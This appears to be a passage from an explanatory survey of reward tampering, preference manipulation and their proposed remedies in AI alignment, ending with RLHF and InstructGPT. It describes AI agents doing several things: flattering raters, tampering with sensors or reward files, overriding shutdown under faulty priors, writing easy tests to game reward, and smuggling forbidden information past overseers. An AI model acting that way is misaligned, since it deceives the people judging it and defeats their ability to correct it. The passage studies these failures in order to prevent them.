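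In standard RLHF, the observer compares answers after they have already affected her mood and confidence, which makes it easier for a model to gain by influencing her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) points out that training can therefore push a model to win her approval by flattering her, sounding authoritative or hiding information, as researchers have since observed in trained models. Suppose better research would raise her score for an answer by 1 point, and calling her question perceptive would raise it by 2. If the model can do only one of these, the flattering answer wins the comparison, and the reward model is trained on her choice without any record of her reason for it.

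The effect of flattery may wear off by the next day, but a changed preference persists. These effects are hard to separate in practice because people's choices reflect beliefs, moods and biases as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore combine everything that affects a person's evaluation into a single "cognitive state", $\theta$.

### Preferences that the machine can change

Their model differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways. The reward for an action depends on the person's cognitive state, so $R_\theta$ and $R_{\theta'}$ can score the same event differently. The agent's actions can also change that state. To decide which policy is best, someone has to choose which version of the person should score each step.

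Suppose a system that recommends online content can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want them and would score the first exposure at −100. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, and doing nothing is worth 0, it breaks even after two exposures and is ahead after three. With unlimited time and a discount rate of $\gamma$, exposing him pays when

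$$-100 + 100(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } \gamma > 0.5.$$

The total is −50 at $\gamma = 1/3$ and 9,800 at $\gamma = 0.99$. With the high $\gamma$ that Hibbard wanted, Bob's initial objection barely affects the total, and the struggle against the electrode would affect it just as little.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where the change in a person is permanent. Suppose the changed person would give a higher average reward than any policy that leaves the person unchanged could earn. A system that maximizes the total reward will then choose to change the person if it plans far enough ahead. Planning over short periods prevents slow manipulation but permits other kinds. For example, clickbait gets clicks now but makes people trust the recommendations less later, and only a system that plans further ahead will take that loss into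 account. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

Scoring everything an agent does by a person's original preferences seems to remove its incentive to change them, but it can also keep the person from outgrowing them. If a therapy chatbot learns its reward from Charlie while he still believes in his unhealthy habits of thought, it will keep encouraging those habits when he might have begun to question them. Retraining the chatbot later may not help, because by then it may have persuaded him to keep them.

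A system that follows a person's original preferences can even change them. In an example based on an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it without encouragement and would hate being one. A machine that serves his present preferences encourages him to write. It keeps encouraging him once he is a miserable poet, even though he now scores every further step at −10.

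Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose evaluation counts, and find a serious cost in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | Cost |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even in a single step |
| The person at the start | It locks in early preferences, or makes Derek a miserable poet |
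| The person he would have become without the machine | It gives up improvements that the machine could have helped with, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | In most of their examples, the machine may do nothing |
| The person now, with no thought for later | It permits clickbait and makes the machine less capable |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose, and serving that version may still change him into another |
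| Every version he could become, none of whom may lose by the machine's presence | One dissenting version can block everything, so the machine may again do nothing |

The last rule is one of two that they propose. It permits some influence, such as teaching that every version of a student would welcome, and guarantees that no version of a person ends up worse off by that version's own standards than if the system had done nothing. The rule can be very restrictive, as in Bob's case. The present Bob objects to any conspiracy theories, so the system can't show him any, even though the other Bob would enjoy them.

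The mathematics doesn't determine which version of Bob to trust. The numbers could be exactly the same for a boy who hates piano practice and becomes a man who is glad of it, but most people would side with the man. Any rule that treats the two cases alike will get one of them wrong. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless think acceptable compromises may be possible, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

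People tell these stories apart partly by what a person says about being changed, but the paper's model leaves this out. It can represent a wish such as "don't talk me into this" only through the scores the person gives to the machine's actions. Powell's objection to the electrodes was also based on what people say they want. Allowing for such wishes would help with Bob, but it wouldn't settle every case. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order her fast food.

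## Designs that treat reward as evidence about values

Several designs try to make an agent use reward as information about something else it values, the way a doctor uses a thermometer to learn about a patient. A doctor who holds the thermometer under a hot tap learns nothing about her patient, because she knows why the reading is high. An agent whose only goal was a high reading would use the tap. Other designs keep reward or approval as the target but change which rewards the agent plans for.

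### Learning an unknown utility function

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey first takes reward out of the agent's goal. He gives the agent a utility function $U$ that scores its complete history $h$, meaning everything it does and observes. If $P(h \mid a)$ is the probability of history $h$ after action $a$, this *observation-utility agent* chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a)\, U(h).$$

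The designers can write a $U$ that gives a low score to any history in which the agent covers its own camera. But they have to write it in advance, and a careless $U$ still lets the agent score well by falsifying its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent did this because its utility function defined success by what the agent saw.

A value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions, with a probability for each that depends on the history:

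$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

The inner sum is the expected utility of a history, given what that history reveals about which candidate is right.

Suppose the household robot is back in the living room of its owner's mother, with two candidates at probability 0.5 each. Under $U_1$ a room is good when its occupant can live in it as she likes, and under $U_2$ it is good when the floor is empty. The robot leaves her walking stick beside the armchair, and she says "well done". It thinks she would say this with probability 0.9 if $U_1$ were right and 0.2 if $U_2$ were right, so

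$$P(U_1 \mid \text{praise}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82.$$

The robot would gain nothing by playing a recording of "well done" into its own microphone. The microphone would pick up the words regardless of what she wants, so their likelihood is 1 under both candidates, and the probability of $U_1$ stays at 0.5.

This works only if the robot's update rule accounts for where the sound came from. If the rule applies the likelihoods 0.9 and 0.2 whenever the microphone registers praise, the recording also raises the probability of $U_1$ to 0.82, and the robot can give itself whichever values are easiest to satisfy. Most of the original difficulty is now in specifying $P(U \mid h)$, which Dewey leaves to the designers.

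A forum post, *value learners and wireheading*, uses a drone delivering a sandwich to explain another feature of the formula, which is that the agent must judge an action by the utility function it will have afterwards. Suppose the customer is equally likely to want cheese or ham, the right sandwich is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking reduces the value by 0.1. If the drone judges by its current even odds, delivering either sandwich is worth 0.5 and asking first is worth only 0.4. If it judges by what it will believe after hearing the answer, asking is worth 0.9. According to the post, judging by future utility functions looks risky because an agent might steer towards a convenient one, but the agent can't simply rewrite its utility function, because the probability distribution fixes beforehand which actions and observations may change it. This is a good answer to the worry about rewriting,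 but the recording shows that a badly chosen distribution still lets the agent steer towards a convenient utility function.

Learning values differs from learning facts because the learner already has some values while it learns. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that those values can make it unwilling to learn new ones or eager to manipulate the process. Soares describes an extreme case in which a machine currently gives high ratings to mechanical dolls that mimic happiness, and predicts that more training data would lower those ratings. If it chooses actions by its current ratings, it may remove the part of itself that learns values. Armstrong found a condition that fully solves the problem for agents that hold probabilities over utility functions, and Everitt and Hutter later adapted it.

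### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard gave up on reward from the environment at about this time. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he wrote in April 2012 that such rewards are not "a reasonable model" of how real-world agents compute their utility functions. He added that he had used "reinforcement learning" loosely, for any agent that maximises discounted future utility. This partly clarifies and partly withdraws his earlier position, since the 2001 column used a happiness recogniser's output as the machine's reward.

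His replacement computes utility in two steps, as Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, explains. The agent first finds the program $q$ that best accounts for its history $h$, with a preference for short programs. It then scores the states of the world that this program implies:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, \lambda(h))\; u_{\lambda(h)}(h, z).$$

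Here $\rho(q)$ is the prior probability of a program, and $z$ is a possible sequence of the world's hidden states. Hibbard used his dogs as an example. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and this belief satisfied his wish for them to be happy. A film could change what he saw and heard without changing what he believed about the dogs.

He tested the idea on two small artificial worlds. In one, the agent watches a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then moves at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the position correctly, and it can replace its view of the switch with anything it likes. If it leaves the view unaltered, it can predict three steps out of four and must guess the other, which gives an average of $(3 \times 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. With a false view it has to guess every time and averages only 0.5, so it doesn't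 alter its view. In the other world, the agent must match a hidden variable by inferring it from two visible ones. The pattern has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at each step, so the agent has to keep watching.

Both agents keep their sensors accurate because bad information lowers their scores. Hibbard notes that this incentive disappears in a fully predictable world, since an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe. He also acknowledges that two examples aren't a proof. A more serious limit for his purpose is that neither agent can affect the variables it has to predict. The examples therefore don't cover a machine that can change the people whose happiness it scores.

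The utility function must also refer to objects in a model that doesn't exist when the designers write it. To reward the machine when John Smith is healthy, they supply a description of him, and the machine looks for something in its model that fits. It may find nothing and either fail or keep searching, or it may choose the wrong thing and work for that instead. An agent in the 2014 book, for example, mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Soares's diamond-making machine had the same problem when it discovered nuclear physics and lost track of carbon.

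Hibbard also proved that such an agent won't rewrite its own utility function, whether its values are good or bad, provided that it makes changes only for a strict gain and the environment can't read or alter its program.

### Letting people as they are now judge the future

By 2014 Hibbard had concluded that people can't write down what they value. His book cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women, and the researchers secretly handed some of them the one they had rejected. Many happily explained why they had preferred it. He thought machines should learn values statistically instead, much as translation programs had improved once they learned from large amounts of real text rather than from linguists' rules.

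This creates a circular problem, because only a powerful machine could learn human values well, and a powerful machine is safe only if it already has them. Hibbard proposed building the machine in two stages. In the first, a system builds a model of the world and takes no actions except to report the model. It gets its information from many simple assistants, each of which talks with one person and never with the other assistants, so none of them learns enough about society to manipulate it. In the second stage, a new agent uses the finished model to act, and scores possible futures by asking the modelled people to evaluate them.

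The crucial choice is which version of each person to ask. Let $u_d^{\,t}(x)$ be the score that person $d$, as she is at time $t$, would give to future $x$. Hibbard's first formula averages the scores of the people who would live in that future, and his corrected formula averages the scores of people as they are now:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_d^{\,\text{later}}(x) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_d^{\,\text{now}}(x).$$

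Suppose the machine could either operate on a woman's brain so that she would give any life a score of 1, or help her find work that she would score at 0.8 both before and after starting it. The machine would operate if it followed the first formula. The second formula uses the score she would give before the operation, so if she scores the operated life at 0.05, the machine helps her find work. Hibbard concedes that his 2001 proposal was open to this kind of corruption, since a machine rewarded for expressions of happiness might alter people so that they express more of it. The second formula also answers Powell's objection about permanently switched-on satisfaction centres, at least for people who would be horrified by them today.

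Asking people as they are now may lead the machine to hold them to views they would have outgrown, the same problem that Carroll and colleagues found in using a person's original preferences. Hibbard would therefore update the model regularly. The update is part of the machine's definition, so the machine doesn't choose it. But he admits that a machine maximising its present utility function might see the coming update as a threat and try to remove it. To prevent this, he goes on to propose in the book a more complicated agent that models itself.

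Hibbard says nobody could compute his equations exactly with the resources of this universe, so any real machine would have to approximate them. The machine would also have to watch people closely enough to predict their answers, and he calls the design very intrusive.

### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter wanted the convenience of a reward signal without the incentive to tamper with it. Their *value reinforcement learning* gives the agent two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will receive reward $r$ in state $s$, including any effect of tampering. $C(u)$ is its probability for each candidate utility function, from which it can work out $C(r \mid s)$, the probability that an honest reward in that state would be $r$. After each reward, the agent averages the candidates' scores for the state it is in, and it values an action by the average it expects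 to reach:

$$\bar{u}(s, r) = \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r), \qquad V(a) = \sum_{s,r} \bar{u}(s, r)\, B(r \mid s)\, B(s \mid a).$$

With the term $C(u \mid s, r)$, the agent treats every reward as honest, the same careless rule that let the robot learn from its own recording, and with the same effect. In Everitt and Hutter's basic version, an honest reward equals the true utility of the state. After a reward of $r$, the only utility functions still possible are those with $u(s) = r$, so the expected utility is $r$. Without further restrictions, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement learner.

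They illustrate the result with a chess-playing agent that assigns a probability of 2/3 to "winning is good" and 1/3 to "losing is good". It can stay in a neutral position, worth 0 under both, or lose the game and fix its sensor at 1. Only "losing is good" gives a lost game a utility of 1, so after the false reading the agent is certain that losing is good and values the loss at 1. It therefore loses on purpose, even though by its original beliefs a loss is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, which is less than the neutral position.

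Their remedy is to forbid any action that might lead to a state where the two sets of beliefs disagree about the reward. An action is allowed only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every } r \text{ and every } s \text{ with } B(s \mid a) > 0.$$

The test also works when the likelihoods aren't 0 or 1, as in the walking-stick example. Before the mother speaks, the chance of honest praise is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. If the robot lets her speak for herself, $B$ and $C$ both give 0.55. If it plays the recording, $B$ gives 1 and $C$ still gives 0.55, so the constraint rules out playing it.

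An allowed action can't be expected to shift the agent's beliefs in a chosen direction. Praise would raise the probability of $U_1$ to 0.82, and silence would lower it to 0.11. Weighted by their chances, these average $0.55 \times 0.82 + 0.45 \times 0.11 \approx 0.5$, which is where the robot started. This is the condition taken from Armstrong, who called it conservation of expected ethics. Everitt and Hutter compare it to opening a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't make anyone more confident that there is milk inside, though seeing milk should. For an agent that obeys the constraint, the value of an action reduces to

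$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s),$$

and the reward has dropped out. The designers don't have to list the ways in which an agent might tamper, which makes the constraint far more practical than a list of forbidden acts.

Everitt and Hutter tried this on a toy problem with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. Each state combined one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensor settings. The sensor could report the reward accurately, reverse its sign, or stick at −3 or at 3, the lowest and highest rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent recovered $C$ accurately from $B$, and under most settings of the problem it could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

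The test conditions were very favourable to the agent. It acted only once and could go directly to any state. The researchers also gave it two states where the sensor was known to be accurate, and it worked out $C$ from these. A real agent would need many such states, and nobody knows how much worse the result would be if $B$ and $C$ agreed only roughly. Candidates such as "utility is whatever the sensor reads" are especially troublesome because they fit every reward the agent could receive, whether or not the sensor is accurate. This is another form of the camera hypothesis of Cohen and colleagues, and only a low prior probability keeps it from dominating the agent's beliefs.

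The constraint might also prevent some kinds of observer manipulation. A flattered owner praises more often than $C$ predicts, so the constraint would forbid the flattery. But if her ordinary evaluations already reflect a weakness for compliments, an agent that learned $C$ from them will expect the extra praise, and the constraint will allow the flattery. The model doesn't cover the case of the toys under the sofa, because it assumes that the observer never misses anything.

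### Learning in a shared game

People reveal what they want through everything they do, and reward is only a small part of it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell turned this into a game for two players in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human and a robot receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, but only the human knows $\theta$, which describes what she wants. The robot updates its beliefs from what she does:

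$$P(\theta \mid a^H) \propto P(a^H \mid \theta)\, P(\theta).$$

The human has a reason to teach because both players gain from the robot's learning. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1 - \theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, the robot assumes a strong preference and makes 90 more, for a total of $92 \times 0.51 = 46.92$. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. The best demonstration differs from what she would do alone, so a robot that assumed she was acting as she would alone would misread it.

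The same researchers then applied the idea to a robot with an off switch. Suppose the robot has a plan that it thinks is worth 10 to its owner with probability $p$ and −10 with probability $1 - p$. It can go ahead, or it can propose the plan and let her switch it off, which is worth 0. If she makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$ either way, then

$$V(\text{go ahead}) = 10(2p - 1), \qquad V(\text{let her decide}) = 10(p - \varepsilon).$$

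If a plan is more likely to be good than bad, the robot should still let its owner decide whenever she is less likely to be wrong than the plan is to be bad ($\varepsilon < 1 - p$). With $p = 0.6$ and an owner who never errs, deferring is worth 6 and going ahead is worth 2. The robot has a reason to leave her in control of the switch because her decision is evidence about whether the plan is good.

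This benefit disappears when the robot's assumptions are wrong. If a faulty prior gives the plan a 99 per cent chance of being good, the robot will override an owner it expects to err 2 per cent of the time, even if the plan is terrible. It will also override her if its model of her exaggerates how often she errs. Ryan Carey made the general objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), constructing cases in which a programming mistake in the reward function removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. A safety measure is most useful when the programmers have made a mistake, which is when this one may fail. Carey preferred systems that would still obey as long as one small, carefully checked part worked correctly.

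The model of the human is difficult to get right. In Sotala's example, three-year-olds pointed to the larger tray of treats and so received the smaller one. A robot that assumed they were behaving rationally would learn to give children fewer treats. Human behaviour also doesn't provide evidence about every outcome that a powerful machine might bring about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that machines could fill some of the gaps by inferring values from other values, since people value many things as means to something more basic. If a machine infers that a man walks to work for his health, it can reasonably guess whether he would want a vaccine. The guess could be wrong if he walks for another reason, such as to avoid a neighbour on the bus.

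A robot could also ask its programmers questions, but it must know which ones matter. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second. The programmers have stopped paying attention by the time it asks whether happy-looking figures need brains.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning protects the observer from one kind of deception. The robot's aim is to satisfy what she actually wants, so it gets no reward for merely making her believe that it has. But the basic game holds $\theta$ fixed, so it can't model a case like that of Bob and his conspiracy theories. It also doesn't protect the evidence from tampering. Everitt and Hutter warn that inverse reinforcement learners, at least in their simplest form, may alter what they see of a person's behaviour so that it points to a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

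### Planning with today's reward function

A different group of repairs leaves the agent maximising reward, or approval, but breaks the link between tampering and its payoff. Current-RF optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues proposed, changes one subscript. An ordinary agent expects to receive whatever reward function $R_{t+k}$ is installed $k$ steps from now, and the altered agent scores the same future with today's function $R_t$:

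$$\sum_{k} \gamma^k R_{t+k}(s_{t+k}) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{k} \gamma^k R_t(s_{t+k}).$$

If the household robot could edit the file that holds its reward function, it could make every room score 1. Under the left-hand formula, it would make the edit and do no tidying. Under the right-hand formula, it would use the current file to compare an untidy room with a tidy one, so the edit would be pointless. Hibbard's decision to consult people as they are now works the same way.

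The robot's owner may want to change the file too, perhaps because she has bought a dog and no longer minds toys on the floor. A robot that expects the new file to make it stop tidying has a reason to prevent the change. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this by planning as though its future self will keep following the current function. This variant neither resists nor seeks correction. But neither version answers Cohen's objection about the card over the lens, which applies equally to hiding a stain under a rug.

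### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

The recording of "well done" helps the robot because the microphone picks up the false praise just when the robot is learning about the action that caused it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato et al., 2020) separates the action the agent performs from the action it learns about. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, performs one, and asks the observer how much she approves of the other.

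Suppose the robot's owner gives tidying an approval of 0.6 and playing the recording an approval of 0. Once the recording is playing, the microphone registers 1 whatever she says. Under ordinary training, tidying earns 0.6 and the recording earns 1. Now let the robot perform one action and ask about another, and let $q$ be the probability that it performs the recording. The average feedback is

$$\underbrace{q + 0.6(1-q)}_{\text{when it asks about tidying}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{q}_{\text{when it asks about the recording}}.$$

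Tidying leads by $0.6(1-q)$, which is positive unless the robot always plays the recording. Tampering still corrupts the feedback, but it gives the same false reading of 1 to both questions, so it narrows tidying's lead without reversing it. The researchers proved results of this kind for a broad class of corruptions. The method also worked when they tested it in simulated three-dimensional environments where agents could interfere with the feedback.

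The protection fails if the corruption depends on the question. Suppose the false signal is 1 when the robot asks about recordings and 0 when it asks about tidying. The recording then scores higher than tidying when $q > 0.6(1-q)$, which means the robot plays it more than 37.5 per cent of the time. The observer must also judge an action she hasn't seen performed. If she believes compliments are good for her, she will sincerely approve of them, and the method will transmit her approval accurately.

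### Approval-directed agents and MONA

In an essay of 2014, Paul Christiano proposed that an agent should have no goal for the world at all. His *approval-directed agent*, Arthur, works for a man called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Hugh's considered rating of } a\right].$$

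Arthur has no reason to drug Hugh to raise tomorrow's ratings, because he chooses today's action by the rating it would get, and Hugh wouldn't rate drugging highly. For the same reason, he lets Hugh switch him off, so long as he expects Hugh to disapprove of resistance. An error in what Arthur has learned about Hugh can still produce a bad action, but it doesn't give Arthur a long-term plan to defend.

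An obvious objection is that Arthur can't be wiser than Hugh and would, for example, play chess only as well as Hugh can judge moves. Christiano proposed letting Hugh consult copies of Arthur while he thinks, so that the two improve together. This makes the ratings better informed, but it also lets Arthur's mistakes influence the ratings that are supposed to correct them.

*MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2025, puts a similar idea into the training of modern systems. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action in the light of every reward that follows it. MONA adjusts each action only for the reward of that step and for the approval of an observer who looks ahead and judges how useful the step is likely to be:

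$$\max_{a_t}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots\right] \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \max_{a_t}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + A(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Here $A(s_t, a_t)$ is the observer's approval. Knox and Stone's TAMER also left all the foresight to the person, but only MONA was designed to stop agents from learning strategies in which an early step prepares for a later deception. The observer doesn't have to recognise the deception, because an early step that only makes sense as preparation for it earns no credit from the later reward, and she has no reason to approve of it.

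The researchers tried MONA in three settings:

- **Tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so its measured reward rose while the real quality of its programs suffered. With MONA, the tests earned only an overseer's approval of the tests themselves, and the model didn't learn the trick.
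- **Loan applications.** A model summarised an application and then made a decision from the summary. The reward favoured decisions that depended on a personal characteristic it wasn't supposed to use. Ordinary training taught it to smuggle the information into the summary, and MONA did not.
- **Boxes and a camera.** An agent in a small grid was meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with a box and then push in more boxes for extra reward. With MONA it pushed in one box, as intended.

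In these experiments, MONA's agents missed out on measured reward that ordinary training obtained by cheating, which did no harm. But MONA can also keep an agent from learning a good plan that the observer doesn't foresee. Suppose a chess program could give up its queen to win twelve moves later. An observer who can't see the win might give the sacrifice an approval rating of 0.1 and a quiet developing move 0.6. Ordinary training would eventually find the sacrifice, because winning rewards every move that led to it. MONA would train the program to make the quiet move. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can perform worse for this reason, but they expect its agents to exceed the observer's ability in many tasks, since people can often recognise a good step that they wouldn't have thought of. The experiments used two-step tasks and small grids, so it is unknown how much worse MONA would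 perform in long, open-ended work.

### Protecting the signal and protecting the observer

A design can secure the reward signal and still leave its observer exposed.

| Design | Reward signal | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Value learner | Protected if the agent allows for how each reading arose | Protected only if it also allows for its own influence on her |
| Model-based utility function | Protected in Hibbard's two examples | Not protected |
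| Present people judge the future | Protected as far as the model is accurate | Protected against being altered, unless she would welcome it now |
| Value reinforcement learning | Protected for a single action, if the two sets of beliefs agree | Protected only from influence that makes praise unexpectedly likely |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Not protected from tampering with the evidence | Protected if the prior and the model of her are right |
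| Current-RF optimisation | Function protected, inputs exposed | Not protected |
| Decoupled approval | Protected if the corruption doesn't depend on the question | Not protected |
| Approval-directed agent | Protected if the agent predicts considered ratings | Protected from plans to change her later ratings |
| MONA | Protected from tampering that takes several steps | Protected from manipulation that takes several steps |

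The robot that spilled ink on the carpet can hide the stain in one step by pulling a rug over it. If its owner reads the proposal as "cover the ink stain with the rug", she rates it low, and an approval-directed robot or one trained with MONA scrubs the carpet instead. If she reads it as "straighten the rug", she approves, and either robot covers the stain without tampering with the signal or planning beyond the current step.

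## How later feedback-based training differs

When the robot's owner approves "straighten the rug", she is judging a sentence and may never look at the rug. Observers who train chatbots do much the same. They read several answers, choose the one they like best, and seldom find out what happened to anyone who took the advice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into reward. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and video games, and then on language models.

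### Choosing between clips

TAMER and COACH suited tasks that an agent could learn while a person watched, but many tasks take thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, addressed this by asking people to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on the predicted rewards. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agents did.

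Contractors typically took three to five seconds to make a comparison. With 700 comparisons, agents in eight simulated robotics tasks performed nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Agents did less well on Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to follow. But a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without anyone having to define a backflip, using 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves made in under an hour.

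### The three steps for a language model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate such answers by supervised learning.
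2. The models wrote between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked them, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model from step 1 answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and it converts two scores into the probability that an observer prefers the first answer:

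$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\,]}}$$

If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the observer prefers the first. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same chance, while a gap of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game by a similar rule. In training, each actual choice raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, and the change is larger when the choice was less expected. If the model gave the first answer a 0.73 probability of being chosen, the change is proportional to 0.27 if the observer chooses it and to 0.73, in the other direction, if she doesn't.

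The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. In a test that split them into groups, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of the other contractors 69.6 per cent of the time. So at least some of what the models learned applied to new people, though all the contractors came through the same hiring agencies.

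Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors also had to guess what the customers wanted. They prioritized helpfulness to the user during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the reward didn't quite match the standard the researchers cared about. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not to human values in general.

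### A penalty for drifting

The third step doesn't maximise the score alone. If it did, the model could wander into strange text that the reward model happens to like. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model from step 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the policy's answers differ from the starting model's. An answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model receives a penalty of $\beta \log 10 \approx 2.3\beta$.

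The policy that does best under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives an ordinary answer 99 per cent of the time and an odd one 1 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 and 3. The trained model gives the odd answer 7 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$, 36 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$ and 97 per cent at $\beta = 0.25$. The penalty depends only on how rare the odd answer was before this training, whether that answer is brilliant or nonsense.

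InstructGPT was a clear success by the measure its makers chose. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's in 85 per cent of comparisons, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It still produced false facts on other tasks and answered some questions as if their false assumptions were true.

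### Beside the two-layer design

Like RLHF, Hibbard's 2004 scheme trains a recogniser on human agreement and then uses the recogniser's output to train behaviour. The training objective of RLHF's reward model is almost a mathematical version of his phrase about agreement, because the model scores better the more often it matches people's choices. The two methods are similar enough that most objections to his design also apply in some form to RLHF.

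Hibbard's machine would have been rewarded according to how people's lives were going, whereas an RLHF observer evaluates only an answer. If a man with a cold asks for antibiotics and gets them, an upset stomach the following week would lower the reward of Hibbard's machine, at least slightly. In RLHF it makes no difference unless the observer foresees it. Each episode of InstructGPT's training consisted of one prompt, one answer and one score, so there were no later rewards to which the long-term weighting that mattered so much to Hibbard could apply. As in TAMER, the person has to supply all the foresight. This narrowness is also a protection, because a model in such training can influence its observer only through the text she is judging, whereas Hibbard's machine could influence everything around her.

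Hibbard wanted recognition to keep changing for as long as the machine ran, whereas InstructGPT's reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained against it. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the second and third steps, but most of their comparisons came from models that hadn't yet been through reinforcement learning. RLHF therefore has a series of frozen recognisers, one for each round of training, and within a round it is closer to Hibbard's 2001 design.

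Hibbard thought that most of the reinforcement for learning language would have to come from teachers, and he mentioned a general prejudice against "book learning". Language models instead learned language from books and web pages, by predicting the next word, before any observer rewarded them. Hibbard's scheme did include processes that learn by accurate prediction, so he was close about the mechanism, but he expected people to do far more of the teaching. This earlier training seems to explain why feedback from so few observers can have such a broad effect. More than 96 per cent of InstructGPT's training data was in English, but the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages.

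Finally, Hibbard's design has no drift penalty. Such a penalty needs a starting policy that is already tolerable. A model trained on human writing more or less provides one, but a machine that starts from nothing does not. The penalty would also discourage unfamiliar behaviour, while Hibbard wanted a superintelligence that would make people happy in ways no person had thought of.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

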